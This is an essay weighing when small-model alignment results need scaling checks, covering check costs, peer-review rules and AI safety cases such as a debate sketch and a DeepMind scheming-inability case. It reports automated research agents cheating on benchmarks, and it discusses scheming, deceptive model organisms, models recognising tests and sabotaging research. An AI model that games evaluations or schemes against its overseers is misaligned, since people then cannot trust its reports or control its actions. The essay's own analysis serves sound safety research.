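The computing bill for a check can be small. Together AI's *Pricing*, a price list from a company that rents out computing power, lists fine-tuning at $0.34 per million tokens for models of up to nine billion parameters and $2.03 for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion. Suppose the team makes three passes over 5,000 training examples of 400 tokens each, for a total of six million tokens. One run on the 70-billion model would then cost about $12, and five runs with different seeds about $61.

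Managed services like this don't support every training method, and the team also has to test the finished models. If it rents its own hardware, it might need eight H100s, a common type of Nvidia processor, for a day. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual rentals in mid-October were priced at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Together AI charges $3.99 on demand. At these rates, the 192 processor-hours would cost about $530 to $770.

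Researcher time often costs much more than hardware. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour week spent moving the code to a larger model, choosing new settings and reading the outputs costs $6,000. Adding $770 for hardware brings the total to nearly $6,800. If the values in the three cases are in thousands of dollars, the team should run the check where it is worth 17 or 30.5, but not where it is worth nothing.

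The team also has to count the experiments it gives up to run the check. Training compute per token rises roughly in proportion to model size, so one run at 70 billion parameters uses about as much compute as 35 runs at two billion. Those 35 runs could test new kinds of pressure, other model families or side effects. Wen and colleagues chose small models for their search partly because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, which let their agents learn from one attempt before starting the next.

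Delay also does harm, because nobody benefits from a useful method while it waits for a check. Vervaart counts the health benefits that patients miss while officials withhold approval against collecting more data. But the same reasoning supports extending a study already under way, since the researchers have paid most of the fixed costs. A team whose code, data and staff are in place can usually add a larger model for much less than a new team would pay two years later.

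### Checking now or later

Officials who approve medicines often have to decide before the evidence is complete. Vervaart found that of 229 appraisals of new cancer drugs by the British health body NICE between 2011 and 2022, 158 relied on trials in which fewer than half of the patients had died, so the drugs' effect on survival was still uncertain. Officials can approve such a drug while researchers collect more data, or wait for the data. Waiting makes more sense when approval would be hard to reverse or would make it less likely that anyone finishes the research.

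A developer has the same choice. In the case with p = 0.95 and L = 1000, if a fifth of the method's useful life will pass before the check is finished, the best choice depends on when the loss occurs.

| Policy | Payoff if the loss builds up gradually | Payoff if the whole loss comes at adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt and never check | 45 | 45 |
| Adopt now and check meanwhile | 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 75.5 = 69.4 | 45 |
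| Wait for the check | 0.8 × 75.5 = 60.4 | 0.8 × 85.5 − 10 = 58.4 |

If a method that fails at scale would cause losses gradually, the developer should adopt it now, check it afterwards, and drop it if it fails. If the whole loss would come at adoption, as when a model irreversibly leaks secrets, a later check has no value, so the developer should check before adopting. This comparison leaves out the cost of the check, which is the same either way.

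A published paper is usually easier to correct than a deployed model, so a research team can often defend publishing first and leaving the check until a developer wants to use the method. OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining was such a check. OpenAI notes that the earlier work hadn't examined whether the method still worked after the reasoning training that frontier models go through. An outside team would have struggled to answer that question. Waiting also saves researchers the cost of checking methods that nobody wants to use.

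Hoping for cheaper hardware is a weaker reason to wait. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius would raise its hourly rates for four Nvidia processors by 17–21% from October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply that pushed rental prices down. A team can't easily predict whether prices will rise or fall in the next few months, and a 20% change in a $770 hardware bill is small compared with the cost of a week of researcher time.

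### Checking only the methods that survive

A team often has more promising methods than it can check. Suppose it has ten, each with a 30% chance of transferring, and B and L are both 100 for each. Each scaling check uses resources worth 10 units. On average three of the ten methods transfer, so checking all of them brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 300 − 0.2 × 700 = 130. Subtracting the 100 units used by the checks leaves a net gain of 30.

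The team could instead retest all ten methods on the small model first, with new seeds and questions, for 1 unit each. Suppose 90% of the methods that would transfer pass, along with 40% of the others. On average, that leaves 2.7 methods that transfer and 2.8 that don't. Checking these 5.5 methods brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 270 − 0.2 × 280 = 187. The retests and checks together cost 10 + 55 = 65, so the net gain is 122, about four times as much as before.

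This result depends on the retest and the scaling check having different sources of error. If both rely on the same flawed deception benchmark, the team has run two tests but has only one piece of evidence. Retesting also can't identify a method that looks bad on the small model but would have worked well on a large one, so a team that cares about such methods should occasionally run the scaling check on a method it has rejected.

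Better small experiments can also reduce the need for large ones. Wang and colleagues found that a lower learning rate made small models much better at ranking collections of training text. When they used standard learning rates to shortlist a few collections, even the best one on the shortlist could leave the large model with a test error more than 0.25 higher than the best available collection would. With very low rates, the gap was consistently small. Their project took more than 20,000 training runs, which few teams could justify for one decision, but anyone who trains small models for this purpose can now use the finding with almost no extra work.

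### The case for miniature experiments

Greenblatt expects the balance to shift further towards small models. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he accepts that safety research on today's models is mostly less valuable than research on future, more capable ones. But he argues that much future research may still use models about as capable as today's, because computation will be scarcer than labour.

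He argues that a shortage of human researchers currently holds back most safety work. Once AI systems can do the research, labour will become plentiful and experiments will compete for computing power. An AI researcher also uses computing power to think, so we can measure both its labour and its experiments in forward passes (single runs of a model from input to output).

Greenblatt imagines an experiment that takes one million forward passes, while the AI researcher needs only 1,000 to set it up. If the experiment uses a model as large as the researcher itself, the total is 1,001,000 passes. If the researcher instead used 10,000 passes to design an equally valuable experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute, the experiment would take the equivalent of 10,000 large-model passes, for a total of 20,000. The researcher could therefore design and run about 50 of these smaller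 experiments with the compute needed for the large one.

The miniature uses so much less computation that it doesn't have to be as informative as the larger experiment. If it gave only a tenth of the information, it would still give five times as much per unit of computation. Greenblatt says that extra labour won't fully recover the value of larger experiments, and that it is unclear how far researchers can take miniaturisation. Researchers might also work on techniques that need little computation to test, even on frontier models.

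He concludes that methods with principled reasons to work on much more powerful models become more attractive, as do good test beds built around models at today's level. Both conclusions support a team that invests in understanding its small model, but neither rules out checking the result, and the arithmetic leaves room for some checks. After 50 miniature experiments, testing the best method once at full size would roughly double the computing bill, which is expensive but reasonable if a developer is about to rely on that method.

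Greenblatt also gives a reason to use weaker models that is unrelated to cost. Developers may one day suspect their powerful models of scheming, meaning that the models secretly pursue goals of their own. Testing a detection tool on a model organism means checking whether the tool can tell the organism apart from the original model, so the test is invalid if the original is already misaligned. He predicts that the best models developers can trust will be much more capable than today's, but thinks it plausible that they won't be. In that case, a check on the largest available model could be less reliable than one on a smaller model that researchers trust.

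### Cheap labour also makes checks cheaper

The agents that miniaturise an experiment can also scale it up by rewriting the training code, trying several settings on the larger model and working out why a run failed. Chen and colleagues say one of their agents costs roughly $4 an hour to run. If an agent could do the 40 hours of work for the earlier check, the labour cost would fall from $6,000 to $160. Including $770 for hardware, the whole check would cost $930 instead of $6,770.

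Greenblatt's argument and this objection are each right about part of the cost. The check becomes about 86% cheaper, but hardware's share of the cost rises from 11% to 83%. For light fine-tuning, the fall in the total matters more, and a team with capable agents has a weaker excuse for skipping the check than a team without them. For methods that need a lot of training, the cost of computation soon dominates. At Together AI's prices, training on 300 million tokens costs about $610 for Llama 3.3 70B but $12,000 for GLM-5.2, one of the two most expensive models on the fine-tuning list. The team would also have to multiply that cost by the number of seeds and add the cost of the control runs.

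Automation may also make results from small experiments harder to trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents' errors are likely to be harder to identify than human errors, and more correlated because the agents share parameters, training and data. Fifty small experiments run by copies of one agent may all contain the same mistake, so they can provide much less evidence than 50 independent studies. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of their agents' attempts for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

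A scaling check by the same agents could repeat a shared mistake, but it would at least expose a mistake that depends on the small model. If agents produce small results faster than anyone can inspect them, it makes sense to spend part of the savings on larger tests of the few results people intend to use.

### When researchers pay and others lose

The calculations so far combine everyone's gains and losses. In practice, the research team pays for the check, while a developer and its users bear most of the loss if the method fails. Suppose that in the case with B = 100 and L = 1000, the team would receive a fifth of the benefit, through reputation and future funding, and suffer 1% of the loss. For the team, B is then 20 and L is 10.

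Without a check, the team's expected payoff is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 = 18.5. If developers rely on the method only after it passes the check, the team's payoff is 0.9 × 19 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 17. The check is worth 30.5 to everyone together, but the team would lose 1.5 by running it, because the check might fail a good method. A team can therefore make a decision that is sensible for itself but bad overall, without being dishonest or careless.

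Medical research has a similar problem. Meltzer and colleagues note that NICE usually calculates the value of research only for the British population of about 60 million, less than 1% of the world's, although people elsewhere can use the results. They think this is partly justified because one country usually pays for the research, but warn that it can severely underestimate the research's global value.

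They also give a way to add up the value to everyone. It multiplies the value per person by the number of people affected, the share who will actually get the benefit of the result, and the share of its value that remains as time passes. For an alignment method, suppose four developers face the decision this year and four more next year, half of them will heed the check, and the result will keep half of its value in the second year. If the check is worth 30.5 to each developer who heeds it, its total value is

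30.5 × (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 91.5

One public check can serve all eight developers, whereas eight private ones would cost eight times as much. This is a good reason for a funder or a group of developers to pay for checks on widely used methods, but it doesn't mean that every small team must. If a developer will test the method on its own model before relying on it, an unchecked paper may lead only to a wasted trial. L is then small, and the team has a good reason to skip the check. However, the team should have some evidence that the developer will run this test, because developers may assume that the researchers already have.

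### What a passed check cannot guarantee

A sceptic could object that scaling checks don't help with the models people fear most. A failure on the next model shows developers that the method doesn't transfer to every later one, but a pass doesn't tell them whether it will work on the model after that, where a failure might be too harmful for anyone to learn from. On this view, a scaling check can never establish that a method is safe to rely on.

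The sceptic is right about the logic, but in practice a failure is less decisive than that argument implies, because a poor implementation may have caused it, as may have happened in the Sonnet 4 trial. With the error rates used earlier and a starting chance of transfer of 70%, a failure lowers that chance to 23% and a pass raises it to 91%, so a pass is evidence too.

A method's passes on successive models are also evidence that it will work on the next one, but weaker evidence about much later models. Suppose that a method has some fixed chance of working on each new model, that every value of this chance seemed equally likely at first, and that the method has since worked on five models in a row. The chance that it works on the sixth is then 6/7, or about 86%, but the chance that it works on all of the next five is 6/11, or about 55%.

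Even this is generous, because it assumes later models resemble earlier ones. A more capable model may be the first that can recognise every test or do irreversible harm. König and colleagues require larger experiments, but nobody can run these on models that don't exist yet. For those models, developers also need an explanation of why the method should keep working, and safeguards in case it doesn't.

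None of this justifies skipping the check on the next model. For a developer who would otherwise rely on the method, a check is valuable only for the failures it might reveal, and the sceptic accepts that it can reveal them.

### How quickly a pass goes out of date

Developers replace models quickly. The agents that Wen and colleagues described in April 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and by August Chen and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.8. Vervaart reports that medical analysts, by contrast, usually assume information about a new treatment will stay relevant for five to 15 years, or less in fields where new treatments appear often. Meltzer and colleagues say that analysts routinely ignore how long a result will last, and so tend to overestimate the value of research.

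A developer can rely on a pass for longer when less is at stake. In the two earlier cases with p = 0.95, the chance that the method works on the tested model after a pass is 0.855/(0.855 + 0.01), or about 99%. If each new model has a 10% chance of breaking a method that worked on the one before, the chance that the method still works after one new model is 89%. With L = 1000, the developer needs 91%, so the pass is no longer enough. With L = 100, the developer needs only 50%, so the pass remains good enough for six new models.

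The 10% is only an illustration, and the real figure depends on what changes between models. A minor update with the same training process may carry little risk, while a new kind of reasoning training could break a method even if the parameter count stays the same. Developers should therefore decide when to repeat a check based on changes in training and capability more than on how much time has passed. Researchers can make repeat checks easier to run by publishing the exact model version they tested, their settings and their code.

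## When reviewers ask for larger models

A team that works out that a scaling check isn't worth running may still have to defend that decision to reviewers. Suppose the team with the deceptive two-billion-parameter model submits its paper, and a reviewer criticizes it for not testing the training at 70 billion parameters. The reviewer may have noticed that the paper's conclusion doesn't follow without that test, or may only have thought of something else the team could have done, which is possible with any paper.

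### One test in the ACL guidelines

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main language technology conferences, gives reviewers two coded lists of common faults, one for reviews and one for papers. Authors can cite three of these codes against a request for larger models.

H13 covers reviews that say the authors could also run some extra experiment. A paper needs only enough evidence for its own claim, so such requests belong under suggestions, not among the reasons to reject, unless the reviewer explains why the claim needs the experiment. H14 applies the same rule to closed models, whose parameters are secret. Reviewers should ask for a comparison with one only if it bears directly on the claim, and even then the comparison may mean little, because outsiders don't know whether the model saw the test questions in training. Under H16, reviewers should not copy the authors'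 stated limitations into the list of weaknesses. A reviewer who believes a limitation invalidates the work has to argue for that in the review.

Two codes from the other list support the reviewer. Under M4, authors may test a limited number of models if they explain their choice and connect it to the scope of their claims. R2 covers claims about a population that the sample doesn't represent, and one of its examples, about large language models (LLMs), is "LLMs of a certain size != LLMs". A team that tests one small model and draws conclusions about language models in general makes this mistake.

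All five codes lead to the same test, which is whether the stated claim depends on the experiment. ACL Rolling Review comes close to stating it when it warns that reviewers can say that almost any paper would be more complete with some addition. The criticism is valid only if the paper's argument depends on what is missing. One way to apply the test is to imagine that the experiment went badly and ask whether anything in the paper would have to change.

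| What the reviewer requests | What the paper claims | If the result were bad |
|---|---|---|
| The same training at 70 billion parameters | "Training removed most of the lying in one two-billion-parameter model" | The claim would stand, so this is a suggestion |
| The same training at 70 billion parameters | "Developers can use this training to make their models honest" | The claim would be false for some of the models it covers, so this is a valid objection |
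| A second model family at two billion parameters | "This training works in open chat models with one to three billion parameters" | The claim would be too broad, so this is a valid objection |
| A closed frontier model, prompted to be honest | "At two billion parameters, this training beats supervised fine-tuning" | The claim would stand, so this is a suggestion |

A claim that doesn't specify any models, such as "Our training reduces deception", is too vague for the test. The reviewer should ask for a clearer sentence before asking for a larger model, because it is much easier to agree on which experiments are needed once the authors have decided what they are claiming.

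The test also applies only to a paper's soundness. A reviewer may accept that the training worked on one small model and still find the result uninteresting. ACL Rolling Review scores soundness and excitement separately, so this reviewer can give a low excitement score without treating the missing experiment as an error.

### NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

Three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, told their reviewers in 2026 to consider whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. They differ in how they handle requests for more evidence.

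ICLR allows reviewers to ask for additional experiments if these are limited in scope, help validate results already in the paper, and don't significantly change its content. Repeating a short fine-tuning run on a larger open model would usually qualify, but developing a new version of the method for that model would not.

At ICML, reviewers should ask questions only when the answer would probably change their evaluation, and should explain how different answers would change it. A reviewer who wants a 70-billion-parameter test therefore has to decide in advance how success or failure would affect the score. If neither would change it, there is little reason to ask for the test. The rule also helps authors, who would otherwise have to guess whether a smaller effect at 70 billion parameters would satisfy the reviewer.

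ICML separates soundness from impact and wants reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. But it gives "limited evaluation" as its example of a weakness that can keep a technically solid paper at "weak accept". A team can therefore report a small-model result honestly and still lose its place to a team that tested more models.

NeurIPS has authors choose a contribution type, and reviewers must judge the paper by that type's standards. One type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for highly novel ideas that are too large for one paper to validate. The claims still need strong support, so choosing this type doesn't automatically excuse testing a method only on small models. The bar for originality is also high, and a modest improvement to an existing fine-tuning method wouldn't qualify.

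A team whose scaling check failed could submit under "Negative Results". NeurIPS requires such a result to include a deeper analysis and to contradict a widely held belief. The Claude Sonnet 4 trial would have had difficulty meeting this standard, because a poor way of drawing out the model's preferences may have caused the failure. These requirements keep out uninformative failures, but they also make many failed checks hard to publish there.

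### How often reviewers ask for too much

Before chat models became common, reviewers were already requesting experiments that authors couldn't afford. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 NLP researchers. In the previous three years, 30.1% had received a request for experiments beyond their budget and 52.6% had not; 77 people had received more than one. Of those who gave an opinion on the criticism, 65.9% thought it unjustified, and 83.7% of all participants wanted reviewers to justify requests for more experiments.

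The survey defined a criticism as justified if the smaller experiments hadn't sufficiently supported the paper's main claims, which is almost the same as the test in the ACL guidelines. However, authors were judging criticism of their own work, and nobody asked the critics for their side. Students were the largest group, at 38.5%, and academic postdocs and research leaders made up another 34.3%. About 86% of the answers came from the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, and none came from Africa. Lee and colleagues say the sample doesn't represent the field, and researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

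*LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence that doesn't rely on authors' opinions. It studied "lazy thinking", criticism based on a quick rule of thumb instead of careful analysis of the paper. Two doctoral students classified 500 passages from ACL Rolling Review's 2022 reviews, and a more senior researcher helped settle disagreements. The most common kind of lazy thinking was asking for extra experiments without proper justification.

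The result doesn't show what share of all such requests were unjustified, because the researchers used GPT-4 to select passages likely to contain lazy thinking. The students also worked from the reviews, and marked a passage as unclear if they would have needed the paper to classify it. They could see whether a reviewer gave a reason, but often not whether a good reason existed. A one-line demand for a 70-billion-parameter test is poor reviewing, but it may still be warranted if the abstract recommends the method to every developer.

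Neither study counted requests for larger models separately, so they don't show how often such a request identifies a real gap. They do support making reviewers explain their reasons. In a further experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues, reviewers rewrote reviews, some with the lazy passages labelled. Human judges found the rewrites made with labels more comprehensive and easier to act on. Authors at ACL Rolling Review can now report an unjustified request to the area chair, who oversees the reviews of their paper.

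### The emergent misalignment reviews

*Nature* published a detailed argument of this kind in the *Peer Review File* for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Jan Betley and others. The paper introduced emergent misalignment, and its main experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code.

One referee doubted that the finding was important and asked for training data from other subjects, more base models, an explanation of the effect and a test of possible defences. The referee also objected that the main result came from GPT-4o, while the other models misbehaved on only about 3% or less of the preregistered questions.

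The authors replied that their main contribution was to show that emergent misalignment exists, and that its exact size mattered less because it varies with the model and the question. They also pointed to studies that had appeared since their February 2025 preprint. Turner and others, for example, had found the effect in models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it generally grew with model size except in one family. They added their own results for GPT-4.1, which misbehaved much more often than GPT-4o on the preregistered questions.

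By this test, the researchers didn't have to meet all of the referee's requests. The paper claims that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, and neither the lack of a defence nor a failure to reproduce the effect in another base model would make that false. But the referee also questioned whether GPT-4o, which the researchers used to score the answers, was a reliable judge. If it had mistaken harmless answers for harmful ones, there might have been no effect, so the researchers had to answer that objection. They reported that their own reading of the answers broadly agreed with the scores, and that the judge could distinguish a model told to be evil from one told to be helpful and honest.

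The request for other subjects is harder to classify. The paper already included two very different datasets, insecure code and sequences of numbers with bad associations, and its title refers to "narrow tasks" in general. Two datasets are enough to show that the effect isn't limited to code, but not to show how common it is.

In the second round, the referee complained that the follow-up results weren't in the paper itself. This objection seems too strict if the paper clearly cites those results and they test the same effect. ACL Rolling Review accepts evidence from other people's work in support of a claim. Authors who rely on such evidence should still check that the method is the same, because a result for a similar method may not apply to theirs.

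The referee still had substantial reservations, but another referee recommended acceptance, and *Nature* published the paper. Betley and the other authors were reporting a failure, which gave them an advantage that the team with the deceptive model lacks. The reply "We only wanted to show that it exists" is much weaker from someone offering developers a fix.

### What reviewers and authors can fairly say

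A reviewer can argue that the test is too lenient. Authors could claim very little in the abstract, mention in the limitations section that they tested one small model, and rely on readers to assume the method works on larger ones. Readers often ignore limitations, and a paper that presents a new training method implies that someone should use it, though hardly anyone would use it only on the same two-billion-parameter model. Review is also one of the last chances to make authors run a scaling check, since they may have moved on to another project by the time a developer takes an interest.

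A paper's introduction often strengthens the reviewer's argument for testing larger models. If the authors say their work matters because frontier models may soon deceive people, they are asking the reviewer to value a small-model result for what it might do in large ones. The result may not depend on a scaling check, but the argument for its importance does. ACL Rolling Review lets authors mention such aims as motivation, provided they make clear that they haven't achieved them.

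These are good reasons to insist on an honest title and abstract, and to give a lower score for significance if the authors have no reason to expect the method to transfer. They are weaker reasons to insist on a larger model, because a reader who ignores "tested at two billion parameters" may also ignore "tested at 70 billion" when applying the method to a model far more capable than either.

Authors can reply that routinely demanding larger models favours rich laboratories. In the 2021 survey, 57.4% of researchers said they could not run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked computing resources. Of those who gave a figure, 62% had fewer than eight graphics processors, while 15 people had access to about 86% of all the processors in the survey. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry in general had significantly more computing power than academia, and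 most of the inequality came from a few extreme cases.

How much weight reviewers should give to a team's limited resources depends on the method. Many teams can now afford a short fine-tuning run on an open 70-billion-parameter model. But if the method changes how developers pretrain a model, or needs access to a closed one, only a few companies may be able to run the check. A team with little money still needs the same evidence for a broad claim as anyone else, because its budget doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Reviewers should, however, give the team a fair hearing for a narrower claim.

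Asking for larger models can also make the science worse. A team that expects reviewers to ask for 70 billion parameters may spend its budget on one large run and drop the control model and the fresh questions that would have shown whether the effect was real. The risk is greater during the few weeks authors have to respond to reviews, when there is little time to find good settings for a new model. A reviewer who doubts that the training caused the fall in lying should ask for another control rather than a larger model.

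There is some evidence against making frontier models a general requirement. An analysis of AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 used a language model to judge how far each central result depended on frontier capabilities or access. Of the 477 it could score, only 13 (2.7%) needed them. Another 32.9% benefited from stronger models without needing frontier ones. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed frontier models.

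The analyst checked ten of the scores by hand and agreed with five, although none of the disagreements involved the frontier-dependent category. More importantly, the scores measure whether researchers could establish a result without a frontier model, not whether a method developed on a small model works on a large one. The analysis therefore gives reviewers a reason not to dismiss small-model research as a whole, but it doesn't support a claim that a particular method will transfer.

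### What an author can reply

If the claim depends on the larger model and the check is affordable, the authors should usually run it. They should first ask the reviewer what result would count as a success, then train the larger model and compare it with an untreated copy. They should report the result even if it is bad. A failure would narrow the paper, but the authors would learn about it before any developer relied on the method.

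Narrowing the claim takes much less work than testing a larger model. The team could change the title from "Training language models to be honest" to "Reducing lying under pressure in a two-billion-parameter model", and narrow the abstract and introduction to match. The reviewer may then fairly judge the paper less significant, but can no longer call it unsound for lacking a test at 70 billion parameters.

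Authors often compromise by adding a mid-sized model, for instance one with nine billion parameters. This is a good answer to a reviewer who suspects that the method exploits a weakness found only in very small models, and it lets the paper extend its claim to the new size. It can't support a claim about 70 billion parameters by itself, because a method that works at two and nine billion may still fail at larger sizes. A paper that recommends the method for frontier models still needs to narrow that recommendation or give a good reason to expect transfer.

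Authors can also decline the request and explain why the result wouldn't bear on their claim. For example, they could write: "We claim that this training reduced lying in one two-billion-parameter model. That claim would still be true if the training had no effect at 70 billion parameters, and we don't recommend the method for models of that size." The reviewer can check this reply against the paper, and should reject it if the abstract recommends the method to developers. A vague appeal to limited resources is unlikely to persuade anyone.

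## When unchecked results are used in safety cases

A paper that passes review with a modest claim can later be used to support a much larger one. Suppose the team with the deceptive two-billion-parameter model publishes its result and says that nobody has tested the training on larger models. Two years later, a developer cites the paper in a document explaining why its new model is safe to release. The missing scaling check now matters to everyone who uses that model, even though the team has done nothing since it published.

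A safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this definition from the British Ministry of Defence. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and several AI companies have committed to writing them, or something similar, for their most capable future models.

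### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". The developer starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives test results, proofs and expert surveys as examples of evidence. Arguments explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, or why a piece of evidence supports the claim above it. A good case also lists its defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

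For example, a developer might claim that its model will not deceive users in seriously harmful ways. It could support this with a narrower claim that training removed most of the model's lying under pressure, citing the team's paper as evidence. The argument has to explain why a result at two billion parameters should apply to a model that may be hundreds of times larger. The possibility that the training doesn't work at the larger size is a defeater, and a scaling check is the most direct way to address it.

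The developer doesn't always need that answer. In the notation of König and colleagues, the team's paper estimates τ, the difference the training makes, but a safety case mostly needs y(a), here how often the finished model lies. The developer can measure y(a) by testing the finished model, without training an untreated copy for comparison. If the test is trustworthy, it hardly matters whether the team's training or something else made the model honest.

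Evidence about the training method matters more when nobody can trust tests of the model, either because the model may recognise that it is being tested or because people can't tell whether its answers are true. Both problems are likely to grow as models become more capable. Developers may therefore rely most on evidence about their training methods when they are least able to check the results directly.

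### From a paper to a claim about a deployed model

The team's result might pass through several documents before it reaches a safety case, and each writer could shorten it a little.

| Step | What somebody writes | What may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | "In one two-billion-parameter model, our training cut lying under pressure from 60% of questions to 15%." | Nothing yet |
| Citation | "Brief training can remove three quarters of a model's lying." | The model's size and the kind of pressure |
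| Adoption | "Our production training includes honesty training." | Differences between the published method and the developer's version |
| Safety case | "Our training makes deception unlikely." | The fact that nobody measured the method's effect at this size |
| Next model | "Our assessment has not changed." | Differences between the old model and the new one |

None of these writers has to be dishonest. The person who writes the safety case may never have read the original paper, and the sentence in the second row looks like an ordinary summary of it.

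Published work on safety cases already contains shortened claims of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used a training method to reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The sentence leaves out the models and tests behind those figures. The paper uses the result only as an example of risk reduction, but a developer who copied the sentence into a safety case could not tell from it how far the result extends.

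A safety case from Google DeepMind contains two more examples of a qualification disappearing within one or two steps, both found by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In the first, the safety case cites a paper by Ngo and others to show that a model needs situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm, but omits that the same paper also discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness. In the second, the abstract of the safety case describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm in question, but the diagram of the argument makes the stronger claim that the model "could not" cause severe harm.

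### Theory and experiment in the debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a very capable model shows where experiments would enter the case. The imagined model is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a sealed data centre, working for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sending back something like a research paper. The case has to show that the agent won't sabotage the research. The agent is trained through debate, in which a judge decides which of two AI systems has argued for the right answer, and training rewards them accordingly. Debate's designers hope that honesty will be the winning strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie.

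| Key claim | Support that the sketch proposes | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate well | A proof that good, efficient debaters can exist; signs that further training brings little improvement; a guarantee that the agent hasn't avoided useful strategies | Theory and measurement, with a major gap, because nobody yet knows how to get the guarantee |
| An agent that debates well is mostly honest | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate that would be too expensive to run; trial debates to test the human judges | Theory and experiment, with some evidence missing |
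| The agent stays honest during deployment | Continued training on the agent's real work | Engineering of the deployed system |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | An analysis of possible attacks and a calculation of how many bad actions the agent could take | Analysis |

Model size doesn't appear in the proofs, so they would apply to a larger model as long as their assumptions held. But a proof that good debaters exist doesn't show that ordinary training will produce one. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence on that point, from simpler games, and they suspect that training might take impractically long.

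Small-model results could most easily be used to support the first two claims in the case. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues suggest using model organisms to argue that the agent is unlikely to hold back during training, and running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the judges' decisions. They warn that the debate results may not carry over to subjects with no checkable answers.

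They also acknowledge that the experiments so far are limited. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but this has not generalised to settings where that gap was small or absent. Most of the experiments used the same dataset and simple, shallow debates.

The sketch twice treats capability as a limit on the argument, though it doesn't discuss model size as such. Tests might show that a judge model is incapable of scheming, but Buhl and colleagues leave open whether this would work for a sufficiently capable judge. They also assume that the agent can't manipulate its own training, on the grounds that it is not extremely superhuman. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for alignment from the sketch. AISI, where all four work, had earlier made a similar point about whole safety cases, writing that experience with less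 capable models is "helpful but insufficient" because many details will differ.

The calculation behind the fourth claim shows how much an untested assumption about scale can matter. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run, sabotage requires ten bad actions, and experiments on a small model suggest that 0.1% of the agent's actions are bad. The agent would then take two bad actions per run on average. If bad actions were independent of one another, the chance of ten or more in a run would be roughly one in 20,000.

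If ε is 1% in the large model, the average number of bad actions rises to 20 and the chance of ten or more is above 99%. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 95% chance that the small-model figure holds and a 5% chance that the true figure is 1%. The overall chance of ten or more bad actions is then about 5%, a thousand times higher than the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the result doesn't transfer. Buhl and colleagues recommend using a probability distribution for ε instead of a single number, and a developer that skips the scaling check should make that distribution wide.

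### Steps missing from the Google DeepMind case

Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to Google DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness to do so, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities. Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument.

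Barrett and colleagues found that the safety case attached evidence directly to claims without explaining the connection. For instance, it claims that the test tasks reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming, and it cites the tests without explaining why they establish this. The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations on whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests.

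Another step, the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, had even less support. Its evidence is labelled "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short comparison between AI systems and employees. As a counterexample, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million computers without any stealth.

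Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, not a smaller model. A developer relying on a small-model result would face the same problem twice, because it would have to explain why the result holds for the large model and then why it still holds once that model has tools, memory and access to company systems. If a safety case can omit the second explanation, it can also omit the first.

The reviewers may have missed some support inside Google DeepMind, because they worked mainly from the published paper and had little contact with its authors. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They describe the gaps as typical of the field.

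Feakins and colleagues found the same fault in a template for arguing that a model can't carry out new kinds of cyberattack. It too links evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between. Their broader, main criticism is that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without its most important feature, which is that engineers build it up from the start of development until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because planes didn't crash during tests. They think AI safety cases focus too much on whether a finished model passes its tests.

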